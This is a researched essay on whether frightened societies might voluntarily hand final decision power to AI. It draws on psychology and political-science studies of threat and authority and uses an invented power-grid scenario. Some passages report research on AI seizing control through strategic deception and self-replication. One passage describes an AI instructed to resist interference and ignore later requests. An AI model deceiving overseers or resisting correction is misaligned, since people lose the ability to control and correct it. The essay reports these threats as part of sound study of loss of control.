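# Perceived threat and the voluntary surrender of human control to AI systems

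## What would it mean for a society to surrender control to AI by choice?

A society voluntarily surrenders control to artificial intelligence when its people, without being forced by AI systems, give those systems the power to make final decisions and can no longer readily take it back. No country has done this. In 2026 the idea became the subject of a public debate under the name "handover", meaning that humanity would deliberately let AI direct its future. A narrower worry is that people might accept AI control in a crisis. When people perceive a threat, meaning they believe that they or their group face serious harm, whether or not the danger is real, they may become more willing to accept strong authority, and an AI system might one day hold that authority.

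Control over a decision is the ability to make it, change it, and take back the power to make it. Someone who delegates a decision keeps this control. For example, a parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates can still overrule the bank by statute, rewrite its mandate or abolish it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that much of the writing on losing control to AI never defines control. They consider someone to be in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires an ability to set and re-set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinates whose goals fit the overall one. Setting and re-setting goals matters most for the question of surrender. A government whose power grid collapses in a storm has lost some control in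 this sense, because it failed to achieve a goal, but it hasn't handed power to anyone. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) comes closer to what matters for surrender by requiring that people define an AI system's aims and keep final authority to reject or alter its outputs on crucial choices. People could have both for a while and still lose the ability to dismiss the system, so the definition should separately include the power to take back the decision to hand over control.

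Whether control is lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which does not steer its trucks but controls whether the parcels arrive. They draw on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. This is a reason not to treat every decision a machine makes as a loss of control. A legislature, for example, cannot react to an electrical fault within a second. If a machine can, letting it decide how to react may well increase the legislature's control over whether the power stays on.

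### From advice to surrender

An invented case makes the degrees of delegation easier to see. Hackers attack a country's power grid several times in a month. Cutting off part of a grid quickly can stop a failure from spreading, but it also darkens homes and hospitals, so a good deal depends on who chooses what to cut. The legislature passes a law that gives an AI system authority over grid shutdowns for 90 days. It could have chosen a weaker arrangement, and it could end up with a stronger one:

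1. Advice: the AI recommends a shutdown, and an engineer orders it or does not.
2. Veto: the AI decides, and an engineer can stop the order before it takes effect.
3. Review: the AI decides and acts, and people examine the decision afterwards.
4. Surrender: the AI decides and acts, and people cannot in practice recall its power to do so.

Only the last of these is a surrender of control, though the others may also worry people. People already commonly ask AI for advice, even in serious settings. Chin and colleagues mention that US Major General William Taylor consulted ChatGPT in 2025 on leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers.

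A veto is harder to assess from outside, since it can exist only on paper and work in practice as review. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control if the job shrinks to rapidly endorsing whatever the machine proposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some experimental support for this concern: in a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Chin and colleagues recount a workplace example from Starbucks in South Korea, where a promotional slogan reportedly produced by a generative AI tool seemed to mock the victims of a 1980 massacre. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval of the campaign, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan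 later without submitting it for approval.

Review can be perfectly reversible. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant that handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and according to Chin and colleagues the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and committed to rehiring staff. Klarna had handed over thousands of small decisions a day and could still take them back. (It helped, presumably, that people who can answer customer complaints are easy to find.)

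Whether a society has surrendered control or only delegated it subject to review depends on whether it could take control back in practice. A law may let the legislature end the arrangement at any time, but the legislature must also be able to accept the consequences of doing so. Published definitions of loss of control disagree on how final the loss has to be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while several other definitions describe a loss with no clear path back. The 2026 safety report describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between those two. Surrender requires only that regaining control be extremely costly. A government that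 could switch a system off only by accepting months of blackouts has a legal right it will probably never use. Reasonable people will disagree about how severe the consequences must be for an arrangement to count as surrender.

A decision can be permanent even when the power to make it is not. If the grid system cuts power to a hospital and a patient dies, nobody can undo the death, but the legislature can still remove the system the next morning. A system could also become impossible to remove even though every decision it makes is trivial and easy to correct.

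On its first day, the 90-day law counts as review. An engineer might hold a formal veto, but shutdowns that must happen within seconds leave no time to use it. The arrangement is not yet a surrender, because the system may only order shutdowns and the law has a sunset clause, which ends the power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If, by day 90, the grid operator has let its shift engineers go and rebuilt its control rooms around the system, the legislature can still vote on renewal freely and in public, but it has no alternative that any minister would dare to choose. The arrangement has then become a surrender, even though the wording of the law has not changed.

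Military scales of autonomy measure how far people are from the moment of decision, not how hard a system is to remove. At the top level of the model in *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at a US military university, systems act adaptively across complex environments and human judgement is displaced from the point of action. A missile-defence battery could score very high on this scale and still be simple to switch off, while a slow budgeting system in which a clerk signs every line could score low and be very hard to get rid of.

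*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) found from public sources that even at the companies building the most advanced systems, human staff still set the higher-level direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The paper expects that companies may soon delegate some of these decisions to AI, and describes this as a step change in risk because an AI with such authority could approve the release of other AI systems that were unsafe.

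### Losing control without surrendering it

A society can lose control to AI in several ways without choosing to. The best-studied is seizure, in which an AI system works against human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that a seizure would need, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. It rated the evidence "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence's quality and direction, not a probability. The evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. It has little bearing on surrender, since a society could give away control to a system that never deceived anyone.

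In a coup, people use AI to take power from other people, so humans still have control. The 2026 safety report allows for a related case in which someone directs an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be better. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), went further and described one motivated person who cedes control to a capable system by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later requests. Although that person surrenders control by choice, a society does so only if the decision comes through institutions entitled to bind it, such as a legislature, a government acting within its powers or a referendum.

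Drift is the hardest to separate from surrender. People hand over many small decisions, each for a sensible reason, until their influence is gone without anyone having chosen that result. On a large scale, this is often called gradual disempowerment, and the safety reports call this kind of over-reliance "passive" loss of control. In a surrender, by contrast, people know they are transferring final decision power over something, even if they misjudge how long the transfer will last. The border is blurred. In the grid case, the first vote is a deliberate choice, but a routine tenth renewal looks much more like drift. A crisis may also reveal earlier drift. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an accumulative route in which vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point, where control is lost.

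Most research on loss of control has focused on AI seizing it. Uuk and colleagues leave passive and delegated loss outside their scope, Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain for their method, and the 2025 safety report found little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does acknowledge that humans could lose control by deliberately deciding to release highly autonomous systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a risk category that includes humans delegating key decisions to AI. The same category also covers AI decisions that diminish human control, so it does not separate chosen from unchosen losses. Most of the evidence on whether frightened societies give power away therefore has to come from psychology,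 political science and the history of emergency government.

### Threat, disorder and uncertainty

A recurring problem with that older evidence is that "crisis" covers at least three different experiences. Threat is the belief that serious harm is coming. Disorder, which sociologists call anomie, is the perception that a society's rules, norms and leadership are breaking down. Uncertainty is not knowing what is happening or what will happen next. The attacks on the grid would produce all three. People would fear for relatives on ventilators, see ministers contradict each other while shops were looted, and not know who the attackers were or whether they had finished.

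Threat, uncertainty and disorder can also occur separately. An enemy army massing on the border is a threat, but there may be little uncertainty about it, and it may even make a society more orderly. A corrupt state in peacetime can feel lawless to people who are in no particular danger. A disputed election result leaves everyone uncertain before it has harmed anyone.

The distinction between fear, perceived disorder and uncertainty matters because each calls for a different remedy. Someone who is afraid wants protection and may turn to whoever commands the most force. Someone who sees disorder wants rules that people obey, perhaps from an authority with no ties to the institutions that failed. Someone who is uncertain wants to know what is going on, and a good forecast might be enough, in which case AI would only advise. An experimenter who shows volunteers a news report of a bombing raises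 all three at once, and if the volunteers then favour a stronger leader, the experimenter cannot tell from that result which of the three caused it.

None of the three has to match the facts. Chin and colleagues warn that states may bring AI into decisions about war in response to threats that are only perceived, and that sellers of AI tools may have exaggerated. They compare this to "handing over the keys to the city".

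### From crisis to permanence

Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister from 1998 to 2005, was early to suggest that crises could push humanity to surrender control to AI. His September 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, *Is AI a Master or Slave?*, took seriously the possibility that a shift to a machine civilisation would end in the removal of the human element. According to the essay's summary, "the other crises we have created make this outcome more likely". The full text, reprinted in the Jordan Times, identifies these as the climatic and geopolitical crises. Fischer doubted that people could survive on a much warmer planet without an AI-based civilisation, and asked what a country could do about rivals pursuing AI dominance except pursue it too. Together, these crises might leave "little choice but to embrace AI fully".

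As evidence the essay is thin. Much of its case takes the form of rhetorical questions, and it runs together two outcomes that need separating. Its argument about crises concerns people adopting AI because they see no alternative. Its model for what follows is the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the slave acquires skills and one day throws off the yoke, and that is a seizure. Fischer also writes about necessity more than fear: a calm government could reason its way to the same place. What the essay lacks is a mechanism, some account of how a frightened public turns into an AI system that nobody can remove. Spelled out, that mechanism needs four links:

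1. Threat raises the demand for authority, meaning the public's willingness to give a leader or institution more power and fewer limits.
2. People accept AI as that authority.
3. Officials delegate decisions to it.
4. The delegation outlasts the crisis, and people can no longer recall it.

Any link in this chain can fail. Voters might respond to the blackouts by voting the government out instead of giving it more power. They might want stronger authority but insist that humans hold it, particularly after an attack that came through computers. Officials might refuse to delegate because they would be held responsible for the AI's mistakes, or because they like having power. And the law might lapse on day 90, with the engineers returning to their jobs.

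Officials can also delegate to AI without public demand, as Major General Taylor's use of ChatGPT suggests on a small scale. A surrender might then begin with the third link, and evidence about frightened voters would do little to explain it.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If, purely for illustration, each of the four links had an even chance of holding once the one before it had held, a given crisis would end in surrender one time in sixteen. But crises recur, and only one has to end in surrender for a society to give up control. At the same odds, ten independent crises would bring the chance of at least one surrender to nearly one half.

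## Do threat and uncertainty make people want stronger authority?

On average, people who feel threatened favour strong authority somewhat more, but the shift is usually small and depends on the kind of threat and the kind of authority. Researchers studying this have measured at least three attitudes: wanting a leader who can ignore parliament, wanting experts to decide instead of politicians, and being willing to give up elections or civil liberties. A person can hold one without the others. Most of the research is about strongmen, but an AI system would more naturally enter government as a kind of expert.

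### Hard times and strong leaders

Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, argued that economic uncertainty makes people prefer dominant leaders, who are assertive and willing to coerce, over prestigious ones, whom people follow out of respect. On the day of the third US presidential debate of 2016, they asked 750 Americans whether they would vote for Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither. A separate group had rated Trump as more dominant and Clinton as more prestigious. They measured uncertainty by combining unemployment, poverty and empty housing in each person's zip code.

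People in worse-off areas were more likely to choose Trump over Clinton, even after controls for income and political leaning. But they were also more likely to choose neither candidate over Clinton, by almost the same margin (coefficients of 4.51 for Trump and 4.27 for neither). They seem to have been rejecting Clinton, whose party held the presidency at the time, more than seeking a dominant leader. A second survey asked 1,403 Americans directly what sort of leader they wanted for their own town or city. Those in worse-off areas leaned more towards dominant traits and less towards prestigious ones.

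Kakkar and Sivanathan analysed data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in which 138,323 people in 69 countries had rated on a four-point scale the idea of "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". When unemployment rose in a country, approval of such a leader rose too. Reverse causation is not a major concern, since one respondent's taste for strongmen cannot raise national unemployment. But the effect was small. The coefficient was 0.01, so if the unit is a percentage point, a five-point rise in unemployment (a bad recession) would move the average answer by one twentieth of a step. With 138,000 respondents, even an effect this small is statistically significant. Kakkar and Sivanathan thought unemployment increased approval by making people feel they lacked control over their lives, but that feeling accounted for only about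 2% of the effect.

*When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?* (Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi, 2021) points out that these models explained about 0.2% of the variation in answers, and that adding unemployment to the control variables did not visibly raise the figure. In the Trump and Clinton data, the paper found that political ideology predicted people's votes far better than local hardship did. Ideology also affected how people rated the candidates. Liberals saw Trump as dominant and Clinton as prestigious, while conservatives tended to see the reverse.

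A national unemployment rate is a crude measure of individual hardship, so Jiménez and colleagues turned to the hardships and worries reported by 52,325 people in 54 countries, and found clearer links. Each step up in how often a family had gone without food was associated with roughly 16% higher odds of a more favourable view of a strong leader. Worry about a civil war had a similar association. Worry about a terrorist attack was linked to slightly less favourable views, which nobody has explained well.

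Jiménez and colleagues also concluded that the same hardships predict wanting experts to run the country, so uncertainty might raise the demand for leadership in general. That would matter a good deal for AI, but their published numbers seem inconsistent. For every hardship and worry, the coefficients for wanting experts are within 0.01 of those for wanting a strong leader. Yet adding the economic items improved the fit of the strong-leader model about ten times as much as that of the expert model (by 446 points on their measure, against 41), and adding worries about conflict improved the strong-leader model but made the expert model worse. Near-identical coefficients shouldn't produce such different changes in fit, so one set of figures may be a reporting error. If the fit statistics are correct, hardship and fear of war are associated mainly with wanting a strong leader and only weakly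 with wanting experts.

*Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* (Dolan, 2025) describes a larger study by the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway, who used World Values Survey answers from 84,677 people in 59 countries. Conway added up more than 20 items on dangers such as crime, hunger, voter intimidation and war. In every region of the world, people who reported more of these dangers were more favourable to authoritarian government, and the link was somewhat stronger on the political right and in Western countries. But the answers come from a single wave of surveys, and Conway accepts that people who already like authoritarian government may be quicker to see the world as threatening. The outcome scale also combines strongman rule, army rule and rule by experts, so it doesn't show which of them threatened people want.

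Combining threats into one measure may also hide differences between them. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, examined six kinds of threat separately among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Threats of violence tended to go with right-wing views on culture, and economic threats with left-wing views on the economy. Both patterns had exceptions, which few characteristics of the countries could explain.

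### Imagined wars and real emergencies

Experiments avoid reverse causation because researchers randomly assign who feels threatened. In a project led by Lasse Laustsen and Mark van Vugt, 5,008 people in 25 countries either imagined their country under threat of war, imagined its foreign relations were calm and friendly, or received no scenario. They then chose a national leader from pairs of faces in which the researchers had subtly altered one face to look more dominant. *Major study points to evolved psychology behind support for strongmen* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 54% chose the dominant face after imagining war, compared with 46% with no scenario and 42% after imagining peace. The pattern held in 19 of the 25 countries, with Nigeria and Russia among the exceptions.

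The war scenario also made people care less about a leader's warmth, but it did not change how much they cared about competence. This is some reason to think war raises the demand for dominance in particular. Still, preferring a dominant-looking president is very different from wanting to suspend elections.

*Democratic and authoritarian government preferences in times of crisis* (2024) reported three experiments, with 1,021 participants in total, in which hypothetical threats lowered people's opinion of representative government. Threats from abroad did so more than domestic ones. *Do Citizens Become Less Democratic in Times of Crisis?* (Van Severen, Roets and colleagues, 2023), apparently an earlier report of the same work, described a fall in support for democratic types of government and "relatively stronger" endorsement of non-democratic ones. Endorsement of non-democratic government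 could be relatively stronger without having risen, if support for democratic government fell.

Nothing was at stake in any of these experiments, so people who imagined an invasion may have reported what they supposed they would feel, or what they supposed the researcher expected. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, since real fear could well be stronger than imagined fear. Van Vugt and Laustsen mention one partial check. In the first months after Russia's full-scale invasion, researchers asked some Ukrainians to think about the war and others to think about a peaceful future, and those who thought about the war wanted more dominant leaders.

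*Support for liberal democracy in times of crisis* reports contrary evidence from a different emergency. Its preregistered experiments took place in the United States and Britain during the first wave of COVID-19, when people faced a real threat. They separated measures that were merely intrusive from ones that violated basic political rights. Respondents notably resisted postponing elections and banning protests. However, support for illiberal measures rose when the respondent's own party or a trusted expert endorsed them, so resistance may be weaker when a proposal has such backing.

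Fear also seems to change people's political attitudes only when it has some political content. *State anxiety by itself does not change political attitudes* reports an experiment in which threatening participants with electric shocks made them anxious but did not change their political attitudes. Many earlier experiments had induced anxiety with news about political or economic events, and such news might change people's views directly, whether or not it frightens them.

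### Foreign workers and machines

If the content of a threat matters, who or what is to blame should matter too. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked about 3,500 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. Some read that the company was moving production abroad, some that new technology was replacing the workers, and the rest that the company was going bankrupt. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how good different types of politician would be at preventing such layoffs. The authoritarian types included one who sees that using force is sometimes necessary and one who does not feel constrained by the rules.

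Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised people's rating of authoritarian traits in a leader by 0.23 points. Automation raised it by 0.06 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People still thought politicians had more of a duty to prevent automation than to prevent bankruptcies, so they did not see automation as unavoidable.

The 0.23 is small, and it measures opinion about what would work. Someone can believe that a bully would frighten a company into staying without wanting to be governed by one. The headline of McGill University's announcement, *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), overstates the result, because the experiment did not involve electing anyone. The survey ran from December 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so people may think very differently about machines and jobs now. The researchers plan to study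 reactions to job losses from AI.

One explanation Baccini and colleagues offer is that offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, while automation does not. This fits the 2024 experiments, in which threats from abroad did more damage to support for democracy. Ciobanu and van Spanje (2025), in *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad*, similarly argue that a shock from outside may raise support for the government, although bad economic news normally lowers it. But foreign threats can't be the full explanation. In the data of Jiménez and colleagues, worry about civil war was associated with support for a strong leader at least as closely as worry about war with another country. Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, also reports evidence that perceived disorder at home increases support for such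 leaders.

This suggests that in the invented country whose power grid keeps failing, the same blackouts would raise demand for stronger authority more if a hostile state's attack caused them than if a faulty software update did.

### Experts in the pandemic

The best evidence on whether threat makes people want experts to decide comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Existential insecurity and deference to authority*, Foa and Welzel (2023) compared how people in eight Western democracies answered two World Values Survey questions before and during the pandemic. One question was about having a strong leader, and the other was about having experts, instead of the government, make decisions for the country.

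| Share in favour | Year before the pandemic | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong leader without parliament or elections | 26.1% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Experts deciding instead of the government | 52.0% | 59.5% | 58.4% |

Support for government by experts and support for a strong leader both rose by about seven points, but the evidence for the rise in support for experts is stronger. After adjusting for economic conditions, populist governments and political instability, Foa and Welzel estimated that rise at between 8.5 and 10.8 points, depending on the model. The adjusted rise for a strong leader was between 5.3 and 7 points and at best weakly significant. In Germany, Britain and Sweden, more people wanted experts to govern at the start of the pandemic and fewer wanted a strong leader.

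These estimates rest on only 40 observations, each a country over a period of several years. There was also no comparison group, since the pandemic reached every country at about the same time, along with lockdowns and a great many televised briefings by scientists. People may have warmed to experts because they saw them at work, and not because they were afraid. Foa and Welzel have some evidence that fear played a part. In weekly British polls, people who reported feeling scared or stressed were more satisfied than others with how democracy was working, but only while infections were high. Between waves the link disappeared or reversed. (Being satisfied with existing institutions is, of course, different again from wanting to give them more power.)

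The pandemic mostly raised demand for experts, while hardship and war seem mostly to raise demand for dominance, and it isn't obvious why the effects differ. Perhaps people turn to whoever looks able to deal with the danger, such as a general in an invasion or an epidemiologist in a pandemic. No study here tests that directly. If it is right, people are most likely to turn to AI in crises that look like technical problems.

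Both attitudes can also exist without a crisis. Before the pandemic, about a quarter of people in these eight democracies already approved of a strong leader, and just over half approved of rule by experts. *Millions of Americans favor strong leaders over democracy* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a large majority of US adults support democratic values, while millions hold views sympathetic to authoritarianism.

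### Who changes their mind?

Average changes in opinion don't show whose views changed, and political psychologists have long disagreed about which people threat affects. If it affects only those who already value order and obedience, their number limits how far the demand for authority can grow. But a majority could come to want stronger authority if threat changes the views of everyone else.

Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner hold that "normative threat" activates an authoritarian predisposition, a desire for social cohesion that may lie dormant in calm times. Normative threat means signs that a society no longer holds together, such as unpopular party leaders, broken norms or sharply divided opinion. Stevens and Banducci (2022) explain in *What Are You Afraid of?* that under this kind of threat, authoritarians favour more restrictive policies, while people at the other end of the scale,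 whom this literature calls libertarians, stay the same or become more tolerant.

In *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, Hetherington and Suhay (2011) found that perceived threat narrowed the gap between more and less authoritarian Americans. In two national surveys from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, less authoritarian people became more hawkish and less supportive of civil liberties when they felt threatened by terrorism. Highly authoritarian people tended to hold such views already, and perceiving a threat did not strengthen them.

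Stevens and Banducci suspected that each camp was right about different threats, and they used the 2017 British general election to test this. During the campaign, the British Election Study interviewed about a thousand randomly chosen members of its panel each day. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 16,411 of the study's 34,464 interviews took place after the bombing. Because each person's interview date was random, people interviewed after the bombing should differ from those interviewed before it only in what had happened in the meantime.

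The results supported both theories. Libertarians became more conservative as they perceived more danger from terrorism, but authoritarians did not. Authoritarians responded instead to normative threat, which they also perceived more strongly because of the bombing. The design provides good evidence that the bombing changed how threatened people felt, but weaker evidence that feeling threatened changed their politics, because those feelings were not randomly assigned.

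Stevens and Banducci think the behaviour of leaders determines which groups change their views. After the 2001 attacks, Republicans and Democrats sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the Capitol, so physical danger rose while the country looked more united than usual. After the 2017 attacks in Britain, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn linked them to British foreign policy and cuts to police funding, and newspapers criticised him for it. Danger and political conflict rose together, and people at both ends of the scale shifted. If this is right, support for stronger authority is likely to grow most when politicians quarrel over a frightening attack. A government that contradicts itself during a blackout might lose the public's confidence while increasing the number of people who want someone firmer in charge.

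Authoritarianism has several parts, which may not rise and fall together. *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* separates submission to authority from aggression and from attachment to convention, and notes earlier evidence that submission in particular rose during the pandemic. Submission is the closest of the three to what surrendering control would require.

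### Liberty for security, and for how long

Willingness to give something up is a harder test of support for stronger authority than approval of a strong leader. In a survey of Americans shortly after the 2001 attacks, Darren Davis and Brian Silver (2004) found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to trade civil liberties for security. Stevens and Banducci list several other studies of terrorism that had similar results. In Davis and Silver's survey, people who distrusted the government were less willing to make this trade, however threatened they felt.

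Support for coercive policies also depends on whose liberty they restrict. Later survey experiments published by the Russell Sage Foundation found that reminders of threat still had a strong effect, but that support fell when respondents thought of the targets as American citizens and rose when they thought of them as foreigners. *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) likewise describes earlier work in which threat increased support for punishing the threatening group. A good part of people's apparent willingness to give up liberty for security may therefore be a willingness to give up other people's liberty. Voters might be less willing to give an AI system authority over a national grid, because it would have power over the voters themselves.

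Approval of leaders often jumps in a crisis, an effect political scientists call rallying round the flag. President George W. Bush's ratings rose to historic highs after the 2001 attacks. Approval can rise even when the leader has done nothing to deserve it. Foa and Welzel cite research on rural Russia, where villages that happened to lie in the path of wildfires later supported the government more, regardless of how it had responded to the fires.

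The effect usually lasts three to six months, according to Foa and Welzel, who cite a study of American foreign-policy crises. A related measure, confidence that the government could prevent further attacks, began to fall even sooner. In tables from Davis's later book for the Russell Sage Foundation, 66% of Americans had this confidence in September 2001. The figure dropped by 14 points almost immediately, nearly recovered, and then declined over the following years. Economic crises may produce no rally at all. According to the review *Political responses to economic shocks*, losing a job or a large part of one's income changes political attitudes, often only temporarily, and tends to lower trust in institutions.

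A rally that fades can start again, though. British satisfaction with democracy was close to its lowest recorded level in November 2019 and well above its long-run average by April 2020. It fell back over the summer, then rose again with the second wave of infections. Support for a strong leader across the eight countries did not fall back in the pandemic's second year, but the pandemic had not yet ended, so this is weak evidence of what people want once a danger has passed.

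These timings are awkward for emergency laws. The public's increased willingness to defer usually lasts three to six months, so if the legislature granted authority over the grid for 90 days, it might well hold its first renewal vote before that willingness had faded. Opinion should have returned to normal by the second or third vote, unless the hackers had attacked again.

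## Why would people who feel out of control look to an outside power?

People who feel they have little control over their lives may turn to an outside power because it lets them keep believing that someone is in charge and that events are not random. Psychologists call this compensatory control. It would explain why threat makes some people want stronger authority, and it bears on which authority they choose. But the theory's best-known experiment did not replicate, and newer experiments linking perceived disorder to support for authoritarianism rely on a somewhat different explanation.

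### Recalling a loss of control

*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) proposed the theory to help explain why religions and governments enjoy so much support. According to the theory, people need to see the world as orderly. Feeling in control of their own lives meets part of that need, but the feeling comes and goes. When it drops, they compensate by believing more strongly in something outside themselves that keeps order, such as God or the state. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* repeats the 2008 paper's analogy of people filling a glass with a mixture of personal and outside control, adding more of one when there is less of the other.

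Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain that the sense of order also gives people a foundation for rebuilding personal control and pursuing their own goals. If so, someone who puts more trust in a strong government hasn't given up on running their own life, and may well see the arrangement as temporary.

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) describes the founding experiment, in which Kay and colleagues asked participants to write up to 100 words about something positive from the past few months. Some had to choose an event they had total control over, and others one they had absolutely no control over. The event had to be positive so that a bad mood could not explain the result. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how feasible it was that God or some other nonhuman entity at least partly controls events in the universe, and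 how far events follow that entity's plan.

People who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed more strongly in a controlling God. When the questions presented God as a creator instead, the memory made no difference. Kay and colleagues concluded that people were looking for someone in control, not just comfort.

The 2008 paper reported four other studies. In one, reminding people of low personal control made them defend their country's social and political system more. In another, casting doubt on the usefulness of outside systems made people overestimate their own control, which fits the glass analogy. The paper also reported that, in survey data from 67 countries, people who felt less in control of their lives were more in favour of government control. The causation could run the other way, since a government that controls a great deal might make people feel less in control. According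 to the blog site Patheos, the effects on support for government depended on whether people trusted the government or thought it free of corruption.

### Can God and government substitute for each other?

In 2010, Kay and four co-authors went further and argued that trust in God and trust in government are interchangeable, so people would rely more on one when the other looks unreliable. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes four studies that tested this.

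The researchers questioned Malaysian university students two weeks before and two weeks after the country's 2008 general election. Before the election, when the government seemed less stable, students were less inclined to defend its legitimacy and believed more strongly in a controlling God. Anything else that changed during those four weeks could also explain the difference, so the researchers ran experiments. Canadian students read a made-up article in which their government was either close to collapse or in better shape than ever. Those who read about a collapse believed more strongly in a controlling God. A further experiment found no such effect on belief in God as a source of meaning, which counts against the idea that students were only compensating for damage to their national identity.

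In the last of the four experiments, the one most relevant to political authority, participants read a fake article from the journal *Science* arguing that even if God existed, God could not control anything in the universe. They then rated their country's political system more favourably than participants who had read the opposite. In Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010), Kay says that when people see their government as unstable, they turn to God "to fulfill a need for order and control in their lives".

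These experiments were small. One of the Canadian ones had 48 participants, or about 24 for each article, according to Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country*. Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed the experiments from this period on belief in a controlling God and rated the evidence from each of Kay's papers as between anecdotal and moderate. Shepherd and Kay (2020) still argued in *Politics and religion* that secular and religious institutions can meet the same need for order.

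### The failed replication

The 2008 experiment about God had nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that groups this small gave it at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. They repeated the experiment with 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, with Kay as a co-author. All parties, including the journal's reviewers, agreed on the hypotheses and the analysis before anyone collected data, so the researchers could not search the data for a favourable result afterwards.

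Recalling an uncontrollable event did not detectably strengthen belief in a controlling God in either country. On the seven-point scale, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 2.55, against 2.76 for those who recalled a controllable one, which is the opposite of the predicted direction. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20, respectively. The Dutch results were about five times as likely if the memory task had no effect as if it had one, and the American results were about eleven times as likely.

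The task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives, which is plausible given some of the events they described. One American recalled a neighbour quietly paying for their dinner out, and another got a refund for a card purchase that never arrived. Seventy participants could not think of a suitable event. Kay and colleagues had found in a separate pilot study that the task lowered people's sense of control. They left this check out of the main experiment because believing in God might have restored the feeling before they could measure it. But the task did not raise belief in God in the replication, so any loss of control should still have been visible.

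The replication is strong evidence against the specific claim that briefly remembering a lack of control strengthens belief in God. It also raises doubts about the many other experiments that used similar tasks. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite seven experiments in which Paul Lodder and Michiel van Elk, who also worked on the replication, tried several ways of lowering people's sense of control and found no support for any of them. A review of 55 earlier studies had put the average effect of such threats at a correlation of 0.24. Van Elk and Lodder corrected this for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results, and got about 0.19, which is small but not zero.

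The replication did not measure support for government, so it did not test that part of the theory. Its participants also didn't feel that they had lost control, so its results don't show what happens when people really do. *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies* describes the pandemic as an extreme threat to people's sense of control, more serious than earlier financial crises. A free dinner is a poor substitute for a threat like that. Even *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, a later article from the replication's team, says the theory has a large amount of experimental support, while acknowledging the failed replication.

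Hoogeveen and colleagues did find a correlation in the United States, where people who generally felt less in control believed more in a controlling God, but they found none in the Netherlands. They suggest that the Dutch may get their sense of order from the government or science instead, which would fit the theory, but they did not test this. They also note that the belief itself could partly explain the American correlation, since someone who thinks God directs events has reason to report less control over their own life.

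A better test needs a task that does lower people's sense of control. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) used one in the first of the six studies in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*. They asked online workers to recall a situation they could not control, without requiring it to be pleasant, and these people felt less in control than a neutral group (2.64 against 2.96 on a four-point scale). Yet they were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies, and none of the six studies found that losing control increased such beliefs. Conspiracy theories put someone hostile in charge of events, which Stojanov and colleagues think makes them a poor way of coping with lost control. People who want order may look for an outside power that means well rather than accept just any.

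### From disorder to powerlessness to uncertainty

The better recent evidence concerns anomie, or perceived disorder. Teymoori (2016) developed a scale that separates a breakdown of the social fabric, in which trust and moral standards erode, from a breakdown of leadership, in which leaders lack legitimacy and get little done. Scores in 28 countries correlated with national indicators of how well each society functioned, so perceived disorder at least partly reflects real conditions.

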